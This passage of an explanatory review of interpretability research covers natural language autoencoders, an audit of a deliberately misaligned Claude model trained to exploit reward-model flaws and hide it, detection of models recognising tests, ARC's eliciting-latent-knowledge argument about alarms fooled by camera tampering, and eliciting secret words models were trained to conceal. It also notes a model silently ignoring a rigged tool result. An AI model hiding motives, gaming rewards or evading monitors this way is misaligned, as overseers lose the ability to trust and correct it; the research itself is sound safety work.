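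Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that scores on their own tests generally improved during training. On one of these, a classification task, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. But they note that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on all these tests, so the results are useful mainly for comparing one NLA with another.

### True themes and invented details

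NLAs often invent details. One of Bazzani and Mossing's test passages was an announcement for a Korean language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The NLA correctly described an event promoting Korean language and culture, but placed it at UC Berkeley and Loyola University Chicago.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in descriptions of Opus 4.6. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims that named people or quoted phrases. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly level throughout training. Most were at least related to the text. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. A reader who had heard only the theme might guess such a detail, and it looks convincing until somebody checks the original.

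The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true, and the researchers rely on this when they read an NLA's output. But this repetition is not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbaliser describes them all. The same is true of agreement between explainers that share a prior.

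When Bazzani and Mossing directly rewarded true claims throughout training, with Claude as the judge, false claims became rarer because the text became vaguer. For example, the Korean language event became an academic event, "likely" at a university. Rewarding true claims only in the last 50 rounds made the claims more accurate, with a small increase in vagueness. The judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. Its instructions gave no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, so this training does not directly favour true claims of that kind.

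### Whether the descriptions add anything to the text

Other methods train a model to answer questions about activations. LatentQA is a collection of such questions, with answers that researchers know from the context, for example because an earlier instruction told the model being studied how to behave. Activation oracles are trained on questions like these, often after learning to recover the text around an activation. Predictive concept decoders first reduce the activation to a few learned concepts and answer from those, which ties each answer more closely to the studied model's internal activity.

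These methods depend on examples with known answers, and the wording of a question can hint at its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian could guess, whereas an NLA receives no such hint. In the oracles they trained, simple rewording of a question could raise or lower scores by 10%.

A basic check is to ask the same questions of a model that reads only the text. Li and colleagues did this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model trained on LatentQA answered 64% correctly from activations, and so did an ordinary Llama model that read only the text. With Mistral models, 61% of answers were correct from activations and 68% from text. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that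 a method has found anything in the activations that a model couldn't get from the text alone.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the describing model, but not the model under study, on facts about invented people. A faithful description of the studied model's activity could not contain these facts. The describing model still gave the answers from its training 45% of the time for favourite foods and 12% of the time for home countries. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these matches would be due to chance, but 45% is far too high for chance alone.

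The evidence on NLAs is more favourable than Li and colleagues' findings on earlier methods. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a piece of prose and the native language of an essay writer. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and with almost every one Qwen was more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions than when it read the documents themselves. The descriptions evidently contained information that Qwen could not or did not give when asked directly.

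Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same attributes much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so some readers could find that information in the text. Another Claude model wrote the warm-start summaries for these NLAs, and the verbaliser may have learned from them to mention such attributes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test. It applied an NLA to the difference between the activations of models trained to conceal a secret word and those of the original model. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

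NLAs seem less useful for explaining why a model behaves as it does. Bazzani and Mossing cite research in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better at predicting whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour than a method that used only the transcript.

### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its researchers had deliberately misaligned. They first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit these flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour.

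According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found this behavior described as a known bias of reward models. SAEs had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

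The source of that idea is less clear. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained what the model had learned about the Oxford study. Li and colleagues showed that a describing model may supply its own knowledge, and this verbaliser could have done the same. However, NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and earlier research on this model had likewise found no features for reward-model bias at later layers. If the verbaliser had drawn only on its own knowledge, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

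An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned can rely on either source, since both belong to the misaligned model. But the source matters to anyone who claims that the model was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe.

### Editing a rhyme and a reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by changing the model's activity. They reused the couplet for which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned the rhyme "rabbit", this time with Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description referred repeatedly to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and added the difference to the model's activity at that point.

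The edit worked about half the time, with the model ending the line on "mouse" or "house". Other attempts produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers recognise that the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, since the new description contained it.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers incurred a penalty instead of a reward. The resulting change to the model's activity increased odd answers more than a random change did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers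 could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn edited words into a change that affects the model in the intended way. They do not show that the original description was right, because the change might act like an added instruction that even numbers bring a penalty, whatever the model represented before.

### Replies in Russian

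An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Across five such conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it and hardly mentioned any others.

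The researchers suspected that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The descriptions mentioned Russian, which most readers would not do when summarising an English prompt. Finding the faulty examples confirmed the suspected cause of the behaviour, but it did not show whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, as the descriptions suggested, or was only preparing to write in Russian.

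### Whether the model knows it is being tested

Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. In tests of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the NLA descriptions showed such signs 16% of the time, although the model never voiced suspicion. The signs also appeared for 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but Anthropic reports a rate below 1% for real conversations on Claude's website.

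The researchers counted a conversation as showing awareness if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. Two of 50 real coding conversations met this standard, and both were about designing tests, so some references to testing come from the topic of the text. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

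Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. More realistic prompts produced as many signs of awareness as the originals or fewer, though several differences were within the noise. The researchers also shifted the model's activity along a direction associated with being tested. Shifting it one way produced more signs of awareness in all six evaluations, and shifting it the other way produced fewer. This is better evidence than the comparison with real conversations because the prompts stayed the same, so a verbaliser that only recognised artificial-looking prompts should not have changed its descriptions.

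### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is the wrong test for an explanation. They imagine a description with two clauses, the first saying that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and the second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, the score would stay the same if the second were deleted or replaced with a false statement whose wording pointed to the same region of the model's internal space. Even when the second clause does affect the reconstruction, the score depends on how close the result is to the original activation, not on whether the clause is true.

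Denamganaï's experiment supports part of this argument. He used the reconstructor to judge which description best fitted an activation. It ranked the right description above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed only in a single false claim, it ranked the right description higher just 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is compatible with guessing. These rankings also relied on the original activation, which a human reader would not have. The false claims were about the conversation itself, so the test does not show how well the reconstructor would judge claims about the model's reasoning. Denamganaï also treated the NLA's own descriptions as the true ones, so any errors in them would make the comparison less reliable.

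The deletion results can be read in a similar way. Šekrst and Geld argue that related false claims help reconstruction more than unrelated ones because they lie closer to the activation, and that true claims help most because they are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing.

A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence for any particular claim that an NLA description makes about the model's reasoning, although this doesn't imply that the descriptions are usually false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely accept this in practice. They use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for confirmation by other methods. In one case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy.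 The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and ignored the tool. A graph of the influences between SAE features supported this account.

Šekrst and Geld reply that such confirmation is easiest where it matters least. Researchers can check an arithmetic mistake or search the training data for Russian replies, but they cannot look up whether a model believes it is being tested or is pursuing a hidden goal. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but they think it could represent artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested. The experiment that altered the model's activity makes it less likely that the model was simply reacting to the prompt, but the altered direction could itself represent artificiality.

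They propose that NLAs separate claims about what a state does from the words that identify the state. Researchers would then edit a claim and run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. If the result did not change, the reconstruction score would not support the claim. If it did, they could use the difference to alter the model's activity and check whether its behaviour changed as the claim implies, much as researchers did when they replaced Texas with California. This would require some of the work that NLAs were meant to save, but only for claims that somebody wants to rely on.

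Demand for such tools is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. In a December 2026 update on his team's priorities, Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on tools for translating internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main defence.

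## Whether labelled features amount to a human simulator

Developers want readings of a model's internal activity to warn them when a situation is not what it seems. A human simulator can't give such a warning, because it answers what people would have believed anyway. Labelled features might fail in the same way, for reasons that fit into a short argument:

1. Several labels usually fit the evidence that researchers examine.
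2. The choice among these labels favours what people expect.
3. Researchers check labels only on cases that people can judge.
4. So in other cases, a labelled feature may report what people would believe instead of what the model has worked out.

Christiano and colleagues at ARC make most of this argument about trained reporters. They point out that different reporters can fit the same data, that human mistakes favour the reporter that copies them, and that people can supply reliable answers only where they understand what happened. They touch on interpretability when they warn about a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond". But they don't discuss labels written by language models, so applying the whole argument to such labels extrapolates from their report.

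Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, comes closest to making that extrapolation. He considers two classifiers that give the same answer on every statement people can check. One classifies statements by whether they are true, and the other by whether smart humans think they are true. Marks expects that current methods would not let researchers tell the classifiers apart by reading their features, because this would require distinguishing a feature for "true" from a feature for "true according to smart humans", which may be just as hard.

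### How well the premises hold up

There is good evidence that several labels often fit, such as the feature that responds to "coff" and the thousands of accounts of one small XOR network. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between interpretability researchers and sceptics, one participant raises the same doubt about a neuron that is active on French text. It might detect French, or it might do something inexplicable that happens only in French text. Models have several such neurons, which are unlikely all to do the same job. However, many rival labels only reword the original, and a rival is a practical problem only if it leads to a different prediction in some case that matters.

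The evidence that the choice favours expected labels is more mixed. Explainers tend to choose familiar subjects, but labels score well on automated tests mainly when they are easy to apply, and these are not always the expected ones. A preference for expected labels can also be useful. Marks and his colleagues trained a small language model to classify people by profession, using data in which gender predicted the answer equally well. On balanced data, the classifier was 87% accurate for gender and only 62% accurate for profession. The researchers read the 67 features that contributed most to its answers and judged that 55 were about gender. Removing these raised its accuracy on profession to 89%, and retraining the last step raised it to 93%, matching the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data.

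A commenter asked whether the labels had worked only because the general text used to interpret the features included cases that separated gender from profession. Marks thought the ambiguous data alone would have been enough. He conceded that those data could not strictly rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he considered this hypothesis slightly crazy. His judgement rests on a prior, and the success of the edits suggests that the prior was sound. The prior would help less in choosing between "true" and "widely believed", since both are ordinary human ideas and a model trained on human writing has uses for both.

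The premise about checking is too strong. Automated scores compare a label with recorded activity, so they don't require anyone to know the right answer to the model's task, and neither do interventions. But a person or language model still has to decide whether the label applies to each test case. They can check "words containing 'coff'" by reading the text, but to check "the diamond is there" they have to judge what is in the vault, and they may have only the video as evidence.

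### Two features for one diamond

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor has a diamond feature, which is active when the diamond is in the vault, and a belief feature, which is active when a human watching the video would believe the diamond is there. The predictor might need the belief feature to predict how guards in some of the videos react when they think the diamond is gone.

Researchers review 1,000 cases. The diamond stays in place in 600, and robbers openly take it in the other 400. The two features agree every time.

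| Situation | Diamond feature | Belief feature | Reviewed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera works | Active | Active | 600 |
| The diamond is gone and the camera works | Inactive | Inactive | 400 |
| The diamond is gone and the camera shows a fake image of it | Inactive | Active | 0 |
| The diamond is there but the camera shows an empty pedestal | Active | Inactive | 0 |

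An explainer that reads the examples for either feature will probably write "the diamond is there", which gets a perfect detection score on both features. "A human would believe the diamond is there" would score just as well, but it is longer and explainers are less likely to propose it.

If the researchers connect an alarm to the belief feature, a robber can steal the diamond and fake the camera image without turning the feature off. The display will still read "the diamond is there", which is what a guard watching the video already thinks. The feature's activation is accurate, since the predictor does represent that a human would be fooled, but the false label turns the alarm into a human simulator.

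Reviewing more ordinary cases might not reveal the mistake. If one plan in 1,000 involves tampering that people can't detect, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 randomly chosen plans include none. A system that searches 100,000 plans will find about 100 tampering plans, and it selects plans whose videos look good.

A single unnoticed fake among the 1,000 reviewed cases could even count against the right feature. A scorer that watches the video of the fake will apply the label "the diamond is there" and predict activity. That prediction is right for the belief feature, which is active, but wrong for the diamond feature, which is inactive. If the other 999 predictions are right for both, the label scores 1,000 on the belief feature and only 999 on the diamond feature, which is the one it truly describes. A mistake in the training answers favours the human simulator over the direct translator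 in the same way.

### Tests that could separate them

Researchers could stage a theft in which someone replaces the diamond, fakes the image and records what happened. A feature that tracks the diamond should then become inactive, while one that tracks what a human would believe should stay active, so one well-designed case could be enough to distinguish them.

ARC considered a similar strategy for training reporters, in which a human operates the vault, tries to fool other humans and then supplies the answers. Suppose a person could think of 100 software weaknesses, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only a few of the others will miss it. But a bad reporter could answer every staged case correctly by imitating an observer who checks all 100. It would still fail if the AI used a trick that no human understands, such as corrupting the camera's memory through an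 obscure property of transistors.

The equivalent feature would track what an extremely thorough human would believe. It is less worrying than the reporter because nobody trains an SAE's features to pass staged tests, and the beliefs of an imaginary human would be of little use to a predictor. A feature that tracks ordinary human beliefs is more likely to exist, because those beliefs affect what people do on camera.

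Some wrong labels have nothing to do with human belief. *ELK Proposal* describes a design in which an AI must do part of its thinking through a simulated human, and credits Evan Hubinger with a counterexample in which the AI could tell the simulated human what imaginary extra cameras would show. A feature for "extra cameras would show a diamond" would become inactive if a robber tampered only with the real camera, so it would pass many staged tests. But it would stay active after the diamond was stolen if the tampering would also have made the extra cameras show a diamond. Ruling out the belief feature therefore doesn't prove that the remaining candidate tracks the diamond.

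ARC's own suggestion was to look at how a suspicious neuron relates to others. In the vault, the influences should run roughly like this:

diamond's location → camera image → human belief

Researchers could switch off the diamond feature in an ordinary case where the diamond is safe. The predicted video should then show an empty pedestal, and the belief feature should become inactive too. If they switch off the belief feature instead, the predicted pedestal should still hold a diamond, but the predicted guards might raise the alarm. The features agreed in all 1,000 reviewed cases, but these different effects should let researchers tell them apart without finding an example of undetectable tampering.

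A commenter on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* suggests a related check for features that classify statements as true. If one such feature depends on others used for social reasoning and another does not, the first is more likely to represent what people believe. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a winning proposal in which a reporter's answer to one question determines a small change to the predictor's state. The later parts of the predictor then run again, and the reporter answers other questions about the result. A reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge should change its other answers in a sensible way.

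The order of the computation can mislead, however. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first makes the camera show a safe diamond permanently, and only then decides whether to steal it. Humans will believe the diamond is safe whatever the robber decides, so a predictor could work out that belief before it works out what happens to the diamond. ARC used this example to argue against a proposed penalty for reporters that rely on late parts of the predictor's computation. The example also gives researchers a reason not to label a feature as a fact about the world just because it appears early.

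Another test compares two situations with the same video, one where the diamond is safe and one where someone has stolen it and faked the image. If a feature's activity differs between them, it can't depend on the video alone. ARC rejected rewarding reporters whose answers differ between the two situations, because a reporter could use the predictor's state like a random number to choose among the stories a human would find possible. This is a smaller concern for a feature that nobody trained to pass the test, but it would grow if developers searched large numbers of features for ones that passed.

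Researchers might also avoid choosing between the features. The commenter who discussed social reasoning proposed treating a statement as true only if every feature that classified the checked examples correctly marks it as true. ARC gives similar practical advice, which is to train many different reporters and treat an action as suspicious if any of them reports tampering. In the vault, an alarm that sounded whenever either feature was inactive would catch the faked image, even if both features had the same label.

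This works only if the diamond feature is among the candidates. A sceptic in the discussion thought researchers might instead find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear boundary between the good ones and the rest, or find none that corresponds to truth. Requiring all the candidates to agree can also cause many false alarms. If an alarm sounds whenever any of 30 features is inactive, and each is wrongly inactive in 2% of normal cases, independently of the others, the alarm will sound in about 45% of normal cases.

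### Differences that give labels an advantage

A human simulator works out what a person would think of each new situation. Human expectations also influence how researchers label a feature, but the label then stays the same, and the model's activity determines whether the feature is active in each situation. Once researchers have correctly labelled the diamond feature, it can therefore indicate that everyone who watched the video is wrong about the diamond.

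This advantage is smaller when a language model writes a new description each time, as in a natural language autoencoder, because expectations can then affect every reading. Researchers can also undo it. Suppose the diamond feature becomes inactive during a successful fake, and the researchers check the video, see a diamond and conclude that the label was wrong. If they replace the feature with one that matches the video, they have selected the belief feature by hand. Their prior trust in the label determines whether they treat a surprising reading as a discovery or a fault.

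Labels also come from a more limited search than a reporter does. Gradient descent can adjust millions of parameters in a reporter until its answers match the human ones, while a researcher usually chooses among the features of an existing dictionary and a few phrases for each. The SAE's training doesn't reward agreement with anyone's answers about the vault, so a belief feature can appear only if something like it already exists in the model's activity. That is much more likely in a language model, which learns from text about people's beliefs, than in a predictor that never needs to represent what people think.

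The search becomes less limited when interpretations can combine features. Suppose researchers have 128,000 features, each active in half of all cases, independently of the others, and want one that matches 20 yes-or-no answers. Each feature has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching them all by accident, so the researchers should expect about 0.12 accidental matches. If they also allow rules of the form "exactly one of these two features is active", there are about 8.2 billion pairs to try, and they should expect about 7,800 accidental matches.

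Checking 1,000 cases would eliminate nearly all of these accidents, but not the belief feature. The accidents would return with more complicated rules. If an interpretation takes *k* bits to specify, up to 2ᵏ interpretations are equally long, and singling one out takes roughly *k* independent yes-or-no answers. A translation that takes a million bits to write down would therefore need about a million informative cases. In ARC's worst case, translating a concept is more complicated than the predictor itself, and would need far more cases than people could check one by one. Searching for an interpretation is then much like training a reporter, which is why ARC considers the two approaches so closely related.

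Another advantage of features is that people can test their labels through interventions. Switching off a typical reporter changes nothing in the predictor, because the reporter only reads the predictor's activity. A feature is closer to the computation, so changing it can have effects that contradict its label. This helps most when competing labels predict different effects and people can recognise which effect occurred. It helps less if the labels differ only in what they predict about a tampered vault, where people can't tell which prediction came true.

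Even a correct reading of a model's internals may fail to convince people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals must rest at least partly on behaviour. Such evidence could be enough if the model's internal reasoning looked malign and the malign parts also predicted what the model did. This requirement is a sensible protection against false labels, but if people accept a reading only after behaviour confirms it, they will tend to act on labels when they could have noticed the problem without them.

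### Looking consistent

People could also check whether a reporter's answers make sense together. Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor predicts that this will usually corrupt the camera image. It assigns such plans a 49% chance of successful tampering and a 1% chance of actually protecting the diamond. Humans, who don't understand the trick, would put both chances at 1%.

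The predictor therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe in about 50% of these cases, while humans would expect only 2%. A human simulator explains the predicted videos using human beliefs. When the diamond looks safe, tampering and real protection seem equally likely, so it reports each in about 25% of all cases. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and real protection in 1%, with no such conflict between them.

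The strange correlation could expose the human simulator, even if each of its answers looks reasonable. But ARC's counterexample is a reporter that plays what ARC calls the "look consistent game". This reporter starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that would expose it, and adjusts the answers to remove them. To do this, it has to find where humans misjudge what the camera is likely to show, which might require running the whole predictor many times. However, a smaller model that is only somewhat better than the humans might be enough. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model and the intermediate model is only twice the size of the human model, cheating could take much less computation than translating.

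The counterexample, which ARC itself does not consider conclusive, applies more directly to an automated system that revises all its labels until they are consistent than to separate feature labels. Such a system could make its labels agree by moving them towards what people already believe about the vault, whereas no training process coordinates separate labels to pass the check.

A response to ARC's report restates the difficulty in terms of mathematical logic, where an interpretation assigns each word in a language to something in a chosen set of objects, making each sentence true or false. Here the language is English, the objects are parts of the predictor, and the interpretation works like a dictionary between them. Training looks for an interpretation that makes the humans' answers true. If the answers don't contradict each other, some interpretation must make them all true, though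 it may need a very large number of objects. It could assign "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, as long as its other assignments keep the answers true.

A reporter can be truthful in this sense just by looking up every word in its dictionary and faithfully reporting the result, even if the dictionary was built to agree with the humans. This describes a mislabelled feature better than the original human simulator does, because the error is in the dictionary and not in how anyone reads the model. Knowing that all the labelled readings are "true" is of little use unless the words have their intended meanings.

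SAE labels leave less room for such a dictionary because each label has to describe one feature whose activity is already fixed. Researchers can't attach "diamond" to a different part of the network from one case to the next, but they regain much of that freedom if they can attach the word to any combination of features. The response proposes training reporters to imitate interpretability experts, who study the predictor's internal structure, and following the predictor's concepts as they form during training. It acknowledges that the reporter would copy the experts' systematic mistakes, so the dictionary's quality would still depend on the people who supplied it.

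### Human concepts and human beliefs

A label can use a human concept, such as "diamond", without repeating a human belief, such as "the diamond is still there", which may be false. ARC's direct translator also answers in familiar terms, but it takes the facts from the predictor. Labelling every feature with everyday words is therefore not enough to create a human simulator.

ARC discusses a case where the human concept is wrong. An AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers believe in miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party because of a virus, ARC would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real is causing the pattern people call miasma. If a terrorist has poisoned the guests, the humans may again blame miasma, but the AI should say there was none.

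Suppose researchers find the AI's virus feature and label it "miasma". The feature is active after the party, as people expect, and inactive after the poisoning, when people wrongly expect it to be active. People can therefore use the labelled feature to correct one of their beliefs, even though miasma is a mistaken concept. But they would learn nothing about viruses from it.

ARC's main problem is "narrow" elicitation, which concerns questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. For example, an AI might describe the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no single object corresponding to a chair. If someone asks whether this is the same chair as a minute ago, the AI should normally say yes. If somebody has secretly replaced the chair with a copy, it would be wrong to say, "It looks the same because nothing has happened to it." The AI doesn't need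 to explain fields or teach anyone a better definition of "chair".

ARC thinks narrow answers may be enough for safety. People mainly need to know whether a predicted future looks normal for the usual reasons or because someone has replaced the people in it with actors, moving pictures or machines. They don't need the AI to settle borderline cases, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. If AI systems keep people safe, people can leave harder questions to their future selves.

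For this purpose, a labeller's preference for familiar concepts may do little harm and could even help researchers find the diamond feature. A preference for familiar beliefs is dangerous because it could lead them to connect the alarm to the wrong feature. Microscope AI needs more, because its users also want to learn concepts they don't have. A labeller that describes every feature in existing terms could pass all of ARC's narrow tests and still hide the most interesting discoveries.

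A model's basic variables may not match human concepts. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that a network could compute with many separate variables, each stored as a direction, even if many of them have no meaning that people would recognise. According to a comment on the essay, current techniques probably can't distinguish a network that lacks such variables from one whose variables people can't interpret. People studying the network would want to know which is true, because they could learn to recognise unfamiliar variables if it has them.

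### A giraffe made from fifty numbers

The alignment researcher John Wentworth responded to the 2023 dialogue with what he called a rant about how the field was doing interpretability wrong. He wanted researchers to look for a small set of variables that determine other variables almost exactly, or that screen off one part of a network from everything else. If a predictor's video depends on its earlier calculations only through 50 numbers, a change to those calculations that leaves the 50 numbers the same can't affect the video. Researchers could rule out many explanations this way without understanding the whole network, but the screening would have to be very precise, perhaps 99% or better.

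In the SmartVault, this standard would help distinguish the belief feature from the diamond feature, even if the two matched in every reviewed case. The belief feature would not screen off the predicted video from the diamond's location. If the belief feature were held fixed, changing the predictor's representation of the location would still change the pedestal in the video.

One commenter replied to Wentworth that the field already works this way, since researchers look for small circuits and use SAEs to describe each input with a few active features. Another answered that SAEs do almost the opposite, because they replace a layer's numbers with a much longer list, which is not a short summary of the layer even though few features are active at once.

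The commenter imagined a network that draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into 50 numbers for properties such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws a shape from those numbers. An SAE trained on the second half might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because these are common combinations in the data. Each label could accurately predict when its feature is active. But the second half doesn't use a variable for giraffes. If someone set the 50 numbers correctly, it could draw a unicorn even though there were none in its training data, and a list of animal features wouldn't reveal this ability.

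Here human concepts shape the features before anyone labels them. People requested animals by name, so the data contain clusters that match those names, which the SAE turns into features. An explainer can then label the features correctly and still give a misleading account of how the network draws. This is closer to the problem for microscope AI, where familiar labels hide a more general and less familiar method. It isn't human simulation in ARC's sense, because the labels need not repeat false human beliefs.

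A detailed reply accepted the criticism for the drawing network but argued that language models are different because they perform a huge number of tasks, and any one text requires only a few. Giving every task its own variables would take far more numbers than a layer has, and most combinations of those variables would make no sense, such as an animal's height and the mood of a Latin verb. A model may therefore reuse the same numbers for different tasks. An SAE could help to separate the tasks, and its limited dictionary would make it less likely to use a new feature for every possible animal.

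Another reply reported that SAEs trained on a randomised network found much less convincing features, which suggested that SAEs were not just copying structure from the data. Later randomisation tests weaken that evidence. Wentworth also wanted researchers to keep studying whatever their explanation left out until they had accounted for 99% of the behaviour. A researcher replied that, to reach that level, existing methods have to include so much of the network that the explanation is no longer sparse. Wentworth thought this showed that the methods were primitive, while the researcher suspected that the networks themselves were messy. If the researcher is right, precise interpretations may have to be complicated, and ARC's worry about made-up structure becomes harder to avoid.

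### A secret that the experimenters knew

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tests whether interpretability can recover something a model was trained not to say. The experiment is based on the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it. The researchers trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word. The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses but never the word itself, so each model had to infer it. The models also learned not to confirm a correct guess.

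The researchers then looked for the word in each model's activity at layer 32 as the model gave hints. One method, the logit lens, treats this activity as if it came from the last layer and reads off which words the model would favour. They averaged these results over the response and ignored words the model had written. For the other method, they took the most active SAE features and matched them to words using a prepared table.

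A method counted as successful on a model if it found the secret in at least one of ten responses. Some methods could name up to five words for each response.

| Method | Success with one guess | Success with five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word directly | 0% | Not tested |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | Not tested |
| Making the model complete "My secret word is" after several turns of the game | 70% | Not tested |
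| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | Not tested |
| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
| SAE features | 35% | 55% |

Both interpretability methods found secrets that the models refused to reveal when asked, so they did more than repeat what the models said about themselves. But the best method was to guess from the hints alone. Cywiński and colleagues give this result less weight because such guessing is unlikely to work on a model that is actively hiding a complicated goal. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and recommend testing longer secrets, abstract ideas and hidden objectives.

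The researchers could measure success because they knew the secret words. This knowledge also made the task easier. They chose layer 32 because they had seen secret words appear there often, and they knew that each answer was a single common English noun. An investigator looking for an unknown objective would not know which layer to examine or what kind of answer to expect, and could not check candidates against the right answer.

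The experiment also left out the central difficulty of the SmartVault. The hidden word was a familiar one, and nothing led observers to be confident in a wrong word. A label such as "smile" could therefore be both the expected answer and the true one. The experiment's success shows that information can be read from a model whose outputs conceal it, which counts against the view that internal readings can only repeat what people have been told. It doesn't show which answer a labeller would choose if the visible evidence pointed to "smile" and the model's internal activity pointed to "dance".

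Newer experiments often rely on known answers too. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave many copies of a model different behaviours they had chosen, then trained one small add-on that makes every copy report what it learned. The add-on also worked on models trained in very different ways and achieved the best result so far on an existing auditing benchmark. This is encouraging evidence that honest reports can generalise, but the method, like ARC's simplest plan, trains only on cases where people know the answers.

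A closer test would mislead everyone who labels the features, while the experimenters knew the right answer. In the Taboo setting, the hints could point strongly to a wrong word while the model's internal activity still encoded the right one. The explainers and scorers would see only the hints and the activity, and the experimenters would count how often the final label named the wrong word suggested by the hints. They could then repeat the test with secrets that take increasingly long combinations of features to identify. If the labels named the suggested word more often as the combinations grew, that would be direct evidence for the concern about complicated interpretations.
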